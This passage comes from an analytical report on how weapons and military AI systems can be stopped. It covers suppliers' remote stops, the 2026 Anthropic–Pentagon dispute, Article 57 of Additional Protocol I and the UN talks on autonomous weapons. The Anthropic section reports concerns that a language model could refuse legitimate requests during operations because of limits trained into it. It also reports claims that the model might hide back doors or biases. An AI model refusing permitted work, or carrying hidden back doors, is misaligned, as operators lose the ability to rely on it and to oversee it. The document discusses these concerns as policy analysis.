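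Operators with an independent switch still have to know when to use it, so a machine's willingness to ask a human has some value. Overman and Bayati tested this in a simulated grid with patches of lava, using a machine whose original route crossed the lava. The human player could only pick at random among moves that avoided immediate danger. The machine learned to ask near the lava, the human player learned to intervene there, and they reached the goal without a violation. In their model, however, the person cannot override a machine that chooses not to ask, so a real weapon would need the independent switch for that case.

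Designers could also keep the firing circuit open until a person closes it for each shot. The machine would then have to wait whether or not waiting served its goal. Delay would still put the people the battery was defending at risk.

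## Stops held by suppliers and foreign governments

A crew may control the switch in its own firing circuit, but many systems also depend on a supplier outside the armed forces that use them. A supplier is a company or foreign state that provides a system, its software or a service it needs. Suppliers are outside the chain of command and usually have no stop authority, but some can still halt a system by sending a command or ending their support.

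### How a supplier can stop a system

| Kind of stop | Time to take effect once the supplier decides | How the user can guard against it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote command built into the system | Seconds, if the system can receive it | Keep the system off any network the supplier can reach |
| Withdrawal of a hosted service, which runs on the supplier's own equipment | Seconds to hours | Keep a substitute ready |
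| Refusal of new keys or licences | Whenever the current ones expire | Obtain long-lasting keys in advance |
| Refusal of spare parts | Weeks to months, as stocks run out | Stockpile the parts or make them |
| Refusal of updates | Months to years, as the enemy's equipment changes | Obtain the source code and the staff to maintain it |
| Limits trained into a model | At once, whenever a request meets one | Test the model beforehand and keep another ready |
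| Limits written into a contract | No direct effect | Negotiate different terms or choose another supplier |

These times are rough and exclude the supplier's decision, which may take weeks. An expiring licence key works like the time-limited permission described earlier, except that a company or a foreign state renews it.

Suppliers would struggle to stop a single wrong engagement because they seldom see what a system is doing from minute to minute. They can more easily end a whole kind of use, or all use by one customer. They may also want to stop a system that is working correctly if they object to how the customer is using it, which the customer would call a false stop.

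### Services that suppliers withdrew

Ukraine's armed forces have relied since 2022 on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In September of that year, Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, lost their connection and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk reported in 2023 that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on. Isaacson accepted the correction and said the Ukrainians had wrongly believed the coverage reached Crimea.

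The drones failed in both accounts, but only the first account describes a supplier stopping a service. In the second, the Ukrainians would have known not to launch if they had had a map of the coverage.

Reuters, citing people familiar with the order, reported in July 2025 that Musk had cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in September 2022. It said troops lost communications and contact with drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, one man outside the chain of command stopped part of an army's communications during an attack, and the army had no substitute ready.

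Microsoft announced its own withdrawal, so the basic facts are less disputed. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Seven weeks later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere soon after the first article appeared, so the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

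Both companies could act quickly once they had decided. But Microsoft learned from journalists what its customer was doing, and the customer had time to prepare.

A government can also stop the supplier. In June 2026, a United States order meant to exclude foreign nationals led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. Better records of users' nationality would have let Americans keep access, but not an allied army, whose staff are foreign nationals. A force that relies on a foreign company's hosted model needs the continuing consent of both the company and its government. The company may be unable to warn its customers if it gets little warning itself.

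### Exported weapons

Some politicians in allied countries that fly the F-35 fighter have feared that the United States could disable it remotely. The fear spread in March 2025, after the United States briefly suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied that the aircraft has a kill switch. A hidden switch would be a strange risk for the United States to take, since its own air force flies the same aircraft and an enemy might find the switch.

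The United States hardly needs a stop command for the jets it exports, because most buyers depend on it for software updates, spare parts and the data the aircraft use to recognise enemy radars. Suppose that each week 5 percent of an air force's working jets need a part that only the supplier can provide, and that the air force has no stock of it (illustrative figures). Of 40 jets, 24 would still fly after ten weeks and about 11 after six months. Losing jets at that rate is far too slow to stop a particular mission but fast enough to affect a war. An air force with a year's supply of the part would have no jets grounded for lack of it in those six months, though its data on enemy radars would be going out of date.

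Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, argued in Scientific American in 2014 that the United States should consider building kill switches into the heavy weapons it exports. Islamic State fighters had just captured large amounts of American equipment from the Iraqi army. Kill switches would have let the United States disable that equipment without bombing it.

The idea is attractive for weapons the supplier no longer holds, but stolen codes would be as dangerous as in Frankel's proposal for recalling nuclear missiles. Buyers would also have to trust every future American government not to use the switch against them, and some would buy elsewhere.

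Expiring keys would remove the need to send a captured tank a stop command. If each key lasted 30 days, the captors could use the tank for at most 30 days. But an ally under siege, cut off from the office that issues the keys, would lose the use of its tanks just as quickly. A key that lasted longer would help the ally and the captors equally, unless the ally could cancel the key before abandoning the tank.

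### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the largest public dispute over a supplier's power to stop a military AI system, the model runs on networks the supplier cannot reach. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives most of the history. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, and the Pentagon has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy allowed military uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

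In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

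The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

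Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon also cancelled an agreement worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI made a deal to supply the military, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*.

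The Pentagon's reasons came largely from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations. He described Claude as a black box that was controlled by a hostile party and might contain hidden biases or back doors.

In Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company's lawyers answered that it has "no back door or remote kill switch". They and the district court describe how Claude reaches a military network:

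1. Anthropic trains the model and gives it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it before approving it for operations.
3. The model runs on systems that Anthropic's staff cannot log into. They cannot see what users ask it, and they cannot change it or shut it down.
4. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use.

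This evidence comes from Anthropic, but the California court found that the government had not rebutted it and had backed away from the claim of back-door access. The usage policy was a contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The company therefore could not use two of the stops in the table, sending a remote command and withdrawing a hosted service. It could refuse to supply newer models, complain that the Pentagon had broken the contract, or train limits into a model before delivering it.

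### The case for each side

The government's case is strongest on training. Anthropic decides how Claude learns which requests to refuse, and nobody can identify those decisions by inspecting the finished model. Because the refusals are built into the model, they can occur on the battlefield without a remote switch. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the Pentagon feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Such a refusal could occur without sabotage if a company that sincerely opposed some uses had trained its model to be cautious about anything resembling them.

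Testing reduces this risk but cannot remove it. If a model refuses one suitable request in 1,000 (an illustrative rate), a test with 1,000 such requests has a 63 percent chance of revealing the problem, and a test with about 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. The test requests also have to resemble those soldiers will make in combat.

The government had two incidents to support its concern, but neither is strong evidence. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The district court record describes no attempt to stop that operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it. The Philadelphia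 Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* reports that officials cited Claude's use in the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro as a flashpoint.

Anthropic replies that every large language model carries the risk from training, whatever its supplier's contract says. It argues that a company intending sabotage would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept its access. It also points out that the Pentagon kept using Claude for months after calling it a danger. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

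The argument about the quiet saboteur is good evidence against malice, but it does less to answer the worry about an honest refusal. A company that will not permit a use in its contract may also be more likely to train its model against that use. The Pentagon may have phased Claude out gradually because the military had come to depend on it, since removing a tool overnight during a war can do more harm than leaving a doubtful one in place. The phase-out therefore does not show that the Pentagon felt safe. Even if Anthropic had signed a contract allowing all lawful uses, the Pentagon would have needed the same tests, because the contract would not have removed the danger of hidden training.

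### The missile attack and the phone call

A disputed conversation in January 2026 did much to persuade the Pentagon that Anthropic wanted a veto. According to a defence official's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Pentagon's technology chief asked Amodei at a meeting whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile launched at the United States. The official said Amodei replied, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

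Michael gave the California court a similar account but with a different date. He declared that at a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" for an exception to one of the company's limits. The two accounts could describe one conversation or two, and no public recording establishes what Amodei said. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies. Anthropic says in its appeal brief that it offered contract language giving up any operational veto.

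If the policy did require a call to the supplier, it would be a bad arrangement. A ten-minute call would use up a third of an intercontinental missile's 30-minute flight, and the supplier might not answer. Starting a defence would also require the consent of a company that has no duty officer and cannot see the radar.

But the call would have been a legal requirement with no technical means of enforcement. If Claude was already running on a military network, officers could have used it without calling and argued about the contract afterwards. Only a refusal trained into the model could have stopped them, and Anthropic could not have removed that refusal in time after a phone call, because it would have had to train and test a new model. Clearer contract terms would therefore settle the Pentagon's complaint that it would have to ask permission, but only testing and a substitute would help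 with its complaint that Claude might refuse.

### Two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, and the courts disagreed.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27, 2026 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the designation before her did not meet the terms of the law it was made under, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She wrote that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier but could not impose these penalties.

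The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude's continued use posed a national-security risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person" where the other law refers to an adversary. The majority concluded that the Pentagon did not need to show hostile intent, but the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought it did.

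| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent needed | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Anthropic's ability to alter Claude after delivery | None | Not needed for the ruling |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

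By the time of the second ruling, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied on the company's control over training, the possibility that it would supply updates, and the earlier refusals. The reasoning about training is sound but limited, and the reasoning about updates is weaker because a replacement model has to pass the Pentagon's tests before anyone can use it in operations.

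After the appeals ruling, the Pentagon could still keep Anthropic out of defence contracts despite its loss in California. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

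Michael maintained his view in a television interview on November 20, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the court record, and he did not explain the difference. He also said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

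If the appeals ruling stands, a supplier that openly keeps a limit on military use may lose its defence business even if it has no way to interfere with a system in operation. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Some will probably drop their limits. Others may keep quiet about limits trained into their models, which would make the Pentagon's problem worse.

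### Replaceable models

A state can also protect itself by making every model replaceable. It would connect its software to models through a common interface, keep models from at least two suppliers tested and ready, and store copies on its own networks. If one supplier refused a use or withdrew, the military would switch to another supplier's model. Supporters argue that a government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, while a company answers mainly to its owners and sees little of the military situation.

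A military that could replace a supplier would also have no need to coerce it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told reporters during the dispute that the answer to the Pentagon's problem was "to cancel the contract". Cancelling would have been easier if the Pentagon had kept a substitute ready. The Pentagon designated Anthropic on March 3, and Mondaq gives the department's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activity as September 30, nearly seven months later.

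Operators who switch to a second model would have to learn again when to distrust it, because it makes different mistakes. Every planning tool would also need testing with both models, and with each new version of either. The two suppliers may also fail together. If each had a 5 percent chance of withdrawing in a given year, and their decisions were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.25 percent. A further 1 percent chance that a single government order or a failure at a shared cloud company removes both would raise this to about 1.2 percent. An ally that bought both models from American companies would have little protection against an order like the one of June 2026.

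The main objection is that a supplier's refusal can be a useful check on unlawful use. A limit of "all lawful uses" is less firm than it sounds, because the government decides first what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may not rule for years. A company that refuses to take part can force a public argument before the harm is done. Replaceable models weaken this check. If each supplier independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing an unlawful request, a lone supplier would block it half the time, but three interchangeable suppliers would all refuse only one time in eight.

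A supplier's power to refuse was never a very reliable check. A supplier cannot see how the military uses its model on a classified network, so it can't tell when a use becomes unlawful. Companies may also refuse lawful requests, or give way when a large contract is at stake. By February 2026, officials said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" policy for unclassified work, which suggests that one large supplier's refusal may not hold the military back for long.

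A supplier's refusal is much more defensible before delivery than during an operation. If the company states its limits openly when it sells the model, the military has time to look for another supplier, and legislators and the public have time to ask why it needs one. A company that halts a system during a battle leaves no time for either, and it may strand soldiers who were using the system lawfully. Suppliers could therefore keep the right to refuse a sale but give up any remote shutdown switch once a system is in use.

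Limits trained into a model do not fit this division neatly, because the supplier sets them before delivery but they take effect during operations. Suppliers could reduce the danger by telling the military what kinds of requests a model will refuse and providing examples that the military can test. The military would still need a substitute for when the model refuses a request that neither side expected it to refuse.

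## What law and policy require

A government that no longer depends on its suppliers' limits must still obey the law of war, which includes a duty to stop certain attacks. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

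### The duty to cancel an attack

The officer over Kosovo who turned his bomb away from what appeared to be a church did what the article requires. He could see the target and still steer the weapon. The duty is harder to apply to a weapon that nobody can reach after launch.

Article 57's clause on cancelling an attack doesn't specify who must cancel it, unlike a neighbouring clause addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It therefore covers the people carrying out an attack as well as their commander, but not the weapon itself. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a United Nations draft on autonomous weapons, states that the law of war places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A crew can program a drone to break off an attack, but the crew and its commander remain responsible if the drone fails to do so.

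On a narrow reading of "becomes apparent", the duty begins only when somebody learns of the problem. A force could then avoid the duty by building a drone without a video link, because its crew might never learn of a problem. Other parts of Article 57 make that harder by requiring constant care to spare civilians, every feasible effort to verify the target, and feasible precautions in choosing the weapon.

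States have not treated artillery shells or fire-and-forget missiles as unlawful for lacking a means of recall, although the broadest reading of the duty to cancel or suspend an attack would require one for every weapon. The customary law study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, describes the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. The most sensible reading is a middle one, under which a commander who cannot call off an attack after launch must be more certain beforehand that it will still be lawful when the weapon arrives.

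A commander's certainty about a target depends on how quickly the target might change. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus is a military objective only while it is used to carry soldiers, whereas a tank is one by nature. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

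Suppose that a bus carrying soldiers has a 1 percent chance each minute of ceasing to be a lawful target, and a tank has a 0.05 percent chance. A commander who accepts a 5 percent risk of an unlawful attack could let a drone with no communications link search for about 5 minutes if it hunts such buses, or about 100 minutes if it hunts tanks. The real limit for tanks would be shorter, because civilians might come close to the tank or its crew might surrender. Restricting the drone to targets that are unlikely to lose their lawful status, such as tanks, therefore reduces the need for a stop command, provided the drone can recognise them.

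With decision-support software, the approving officer can cancel an attack by withdrawing approval any time before someone releases the weapon, but the officer needs to know of the problem. Before the American strike on an Iranian school, an analyst's note was apparently missed. On the narrow reading, an officer who never receives a warning would not be obliged to stop.

The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I. Most lawyers regard its duty to cancel an attack as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said when it accepted the UN text on autonomous weapons in September 2026 that it was not acknowledging that the text's mandatory wording reflects settled custom.

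### The American directive

The Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems sets engineering requirements that address some of these concerns. One requires a weapon to break off or ask an operator if it cannot finish its engagement within the intended time and area. A weapon with no communications link can only break off, so the rule acts as a preset limit on where and how long it can operate. This would stop a drone that had searched for too long, but it would not stop one from attacking the wrong vehicle within those limits.

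A person has to deal with that second kind of error. The directive requires deactivation procedures and displays that give "transparent feedback on system status". The USS Gettysburg incident shows why the displays matter, since the people on watch did not know that their identification system was down.

The directive comes closest to a time limit in its definition of an "operator-supervised" weapon, which requires that operators be able to step in and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The faulty battery in the earlier examples engages a wrong target every 10 seconds, so accepting at most one wrong engagement would require a stop time of about 10 seconds, and accepting three would allow about 30. The crew's stop time of 50 seconds would be too slow in either case. The directive leaves others to set the acceptable level of damage, and until someone does, testers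 have no figure to measure the stop time against.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles by engaging materiel targets in sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is understandable, because defenders under such attacks need automatic fire and militaries have used these weapons for decades. But it relies on supervision when supervisors have the least time, and an operator with 40 tracks to check would still count as supervising.

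The directive lets senior officials approve weapons that operate without human supervision. They must first check, among other things, that the weapon will end engagements it cannot complete as intended, that operators have procedures for deactivating it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The checks do not expressly include whether operators can recall the weapon after launch. The department's "governable" principle could, on a strict reading, require every AI-guided drone to carry a receiver for stop commands. A looser reading could allow software that makes the drone end its own attack, although that software might have the same fault that made it necessary to stop the drone.

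The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The general design requirements still formally apply, but senior officials no longer have to approve the weapon or confirm that it meets them.

| Part of a stop | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Procedures for "trained operators" to deactivate functions | Which operators, and whose decision prevails in a dispute |
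| Time | For supervised weapons, a stop before "unacceptable" damage | The number of seconds or wrong engagements |
| Key | Protection against tampering and unauthorised interference | How operators authenticate a stop, and how many must agree |
| Link | Termination or operator input if a weapon cannot finish as intended | Whether a weapon must be able to receive a recall |
| Restart | Procedures to activate functions | Who may restart after a fault, and on what evidence |
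| Software changes | Tests that "critical safety features" have not degraded | Whether the stop counts as one of those features |

Some of these gaps are reasonable, since a mine-hunting boat and a missile battery should have different stop times. Each weapon's rules could fill those gaps. The question about software changes seems easier to settle for all weapons at once, because Knight Capital lost its cut-off through that kind of change.

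The directive also excludes mines, cyber tools, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. A separate program that only recommends targets therefore appears to fall outside it. The department's AI principles still apply to such a program, but they lack the directive's detail on displays, procedures and testing.

A defence law that Congress passed in December 2023 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. Another, passed a year later, requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators could use those reports to ask for measured stop times.

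### Unintended behaviour and unlawful attacks

NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a "governability" principle similar to the American one. Under it, military AI should allow people to take steps, "such as disengagement or deactivation", when a system shows unintended behaviour. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration calls for safeguards against failure and also gives deactivation as an example. Neither document is legally binding.

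The American principle requires an ability to disengage or deactivate a system, while under the two international texts doing so is one possible response. A member state could argue that switching a battery to manual fire was enough. Manual fire might be the better response during a raid, so the looser wording has some merit. Both international texts apply to military AI in general, including software that recommends targets.

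All three are triggered by unintended behaviour, which doesn't cover some of the cases in Article 57. A drone that attacks the bus after the soldiers have left may be doing what its designers intended. A force that prepares only for malfunctions may have no procedure for stopping a working drone whose attack has become unlawful. Operators therefore need to be able to stop a weapon because of new information about the target, even if the console shows no faults.

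### "Timely" and "and/or"

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocol on mines sets limits for self-destruction. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts negotiated "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems. By December 2025, the group had provisionally agreed that states should ensure these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

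"Timely" has no obvious meaning unless we know which harm the stop is meant to prevent. Stopping the faulty battery at 50 seconds would be in time to spare its last 11 targets but too late for the first five. A workable definition would be that a stop is timely if it takes effect before the next harm it is meant to prevent. By that definition, a drone that takes ten minutes to recall could be acceptable on a long flight over open sea and unacceptable over a town.

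The words "and/or" matter more because they allow designs that behave very differently. Suppose a drone has enough fuel to search for two hours, and after 20 minutes either a ceasefire begins or an enemy jams the link for the rest of the flight. All the designs below would satisfy the wording if "timely" is read generously.

| Design | Further searching after the ceasefire | Further searching after the jamming starts |
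|---|---|---|
| Recall link only | None, once the recall arrives | Up to 100 minutes |
| Self-destruct timer only, set to 60 minutes | Up to 40 minutes | Up to 40 minutes |
| Recall link and the same timer | None, once the recall arrives | Up to 40 minutes |
| Recall link and a one-minute limit on silence | None, once the recall arrives | Up to 1 minute |

Replacing "and/or" with "and" would exclude the first two designs. It would also require a recall link on a munition that flies for 20 seconds, too short a time for anyone to use it. A rule based on duration would fit better. Weapons that search for longer than a few minutes would need both a recall link and an automatic limit, while those with shorter flights would need only the limit. The drones without receivers at Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia would then comply only if their search was short.

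The December text, unlike the protocol on mines, also sets no maximum failure rate, so a timer that failed in one drone in ten would apparently satisfy it.

The text would not have made the measure compulsory either. States "should" ensure human judgement and control through a list of measures that is expressly incomplete. Under a later paragraph, designers and users "must" take the measures into account, which obliges them only to consider them. A government could consider a recall link, reject it because of the added weight, and still comply.

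### The report of September 2026

The draft that the experts debated in their last week would still have combined a human stop with preset limits. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a September 1 statement by its representative Bonnie Docherty, lists four parts of the draft's paragraph 36: a responsible chain of command; limits on the operation's scale, types of target, time, space and number of engagements; a guarantee that only a human can change the target and mission parameters; and the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon.

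Delegates disagreed about whether a state needs all of these measures. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records much of the argument. The ICRC insisted that the measures were a minimum and that each was required, although the details would vary by weapon. It said the deactivation measure was already mild because it requires only that a user *can* deactivate the weapon. Canada replied that the measures depend on context and are not cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional.

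The ICRC has the better argument on deactivation. A government loses little military freedom by being able to deactivate a system, since it may decide not to. The ability does add some cost and a new vulnerability, because an enemy might forge the command, and these are serious objections for a small drone in heavy jamming.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. The UN's disarmament office lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The report may still include the deactivation measure, but its final wording is not clear from delegates' accounts. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained his revisions the day before adoption and mentioned no changes to that measure, according to another United Nations transcript. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. France's list of missing elements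 did not include deactivation. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on human judgement and control, which might include the deactivation measure.

Those reactions come from the transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. One item on France's list was that the report lacked limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. This affects stopping too, because a cap on duration gives little protection if a drone can extend its own search from 30 minutes to 60.

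The paragraph numbers changed as the chair cut and split the text, so some statements are easy to misread. Paragraph 36(d) concerned deactivation in the July draft. On the last day, Türkiye said that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised. It was apparently discussing the measure on mission parameters, so its statement is not evidence that it opposes a power to deactivate.

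According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that the report covers weapons based on what they can do, whatever their purpose or primary function. An air-defence battery that can select and engage targets by itself would therefore presumably be covered even while its crew has it in manual mode. The report would not cover a weapon restricted to a particular formation that personnel have picked out. None of its deactivation measures therefore apply to a missile that homes on a chosen ship and cannot be recalled, but the duty to cancel under Article 57 still applies to the attack.

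### How long human control has to last

During the final week, delegates considered wording that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgement throughout a system's operation. This would have come close to requiring a working stop at all times. Singapore objected that this would be impossible in air defence, because a person could not intervene meaningfully when a threat may be seconds away. It also thought constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy.

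This objection, like the argument from machine speed, holds for a single intercept at close range but not for an operation with many intercepts. The proposal could have addressed it by requiring the ability to intervene between engagements, with a preset cap where engagements come too fast for that.

Israel rejected the phrase "human judgment and control" because readers might take it to mean ongoing control of the machine, and supported "control and human judgment" instead. In its view, people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Türkiye likewise said that the text should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of use. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control", so that no one could claim a machine supplied the control.

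The ICRC is closer to Israel and Türkiye on this point than its call for a treaty might suggest. It accepts that the law of war does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. People must control the weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, which they can do partly through limits set beforehand. The remaining dispute is whether those limits, and the ability to deactivate the weapon, are compulsory. A drone with no communications link, a narrow search area and a ten-minute timer could satisfy the ICRC's general principle but fail a strict requirement that someone be able to switch it off.

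According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. The ICRC also wants a ban on those that target people, partly because a person may surrender, which can make an attack unlawful within seconds. A distant operator or a timer is unlikely to stop the attack in time, so a ban could prevent unlawful attacks that a better stop command could not.

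Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies and that it sees no convincing case for additional restrictions. It called human control important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. The United States praised the new text on control and human judgement. It wants further work on how existing rules apply and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

China's definition of an unacceptable weapon includes the inability to stop it. A 2022 Chinese working paper lists five basic characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention throughout, nobody can terminate them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve by learning beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a drone that nobody can recall would be allowed as long as it did not learn. The definition would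 restrict much more if the inability to terminate were enough by itself.

British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording leaves open whether a person must choose each target, and in some contexts choosing an area and a type of target might be enough. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to build human control into every stage of a weapon's life. The argument for relaxing human target selection, which the British official gave the Financial Times, is that adversaries will not care about keeping a human in the loop.

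In Geneva, Britain warned against focusing on human responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life, because controls on people, equipment and planning also matter. Those controls do matter, since many of the failures in earlier sections began long before anyone fired. But they can't cancel an attack after the facts change. If Britain lets weapons choose more of their own targets, it will need a stronger stop command or tighter limits on those weapons.

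### The Review Conference

The convention's member states met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, for a Review Conference, held every five years. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked them to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

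The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement and pointed out that 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. That is well above the roughly 100 states that wanted binding rules soon, perhaps because a state can support "an instrument" without wanting a treaty.

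A binding protocol would give states legal grounds to complain when another party breaks it, and it would be harder to abandon than a national policy such as the American directive. Its effect on weapons would still depend on the wording. If it left "timely" undefined and "and/or" unqualified, a manufacturer could comply by fitting a two-hour timer to a drone that can only fly for two hours. If governments followed it, a non-binding standard that set a maximum stop time and required tests under jamming could change that drone's design much more.

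The United States has suggested that the group form smaller teams to work on particular legal or technical issues. One such team could settle how to measure a weapon's stop time, from the first sign of a fault to the end of the danger, both when the link works and when it is jammed. States could agree on that method before they agree whether the instrument will be binding.
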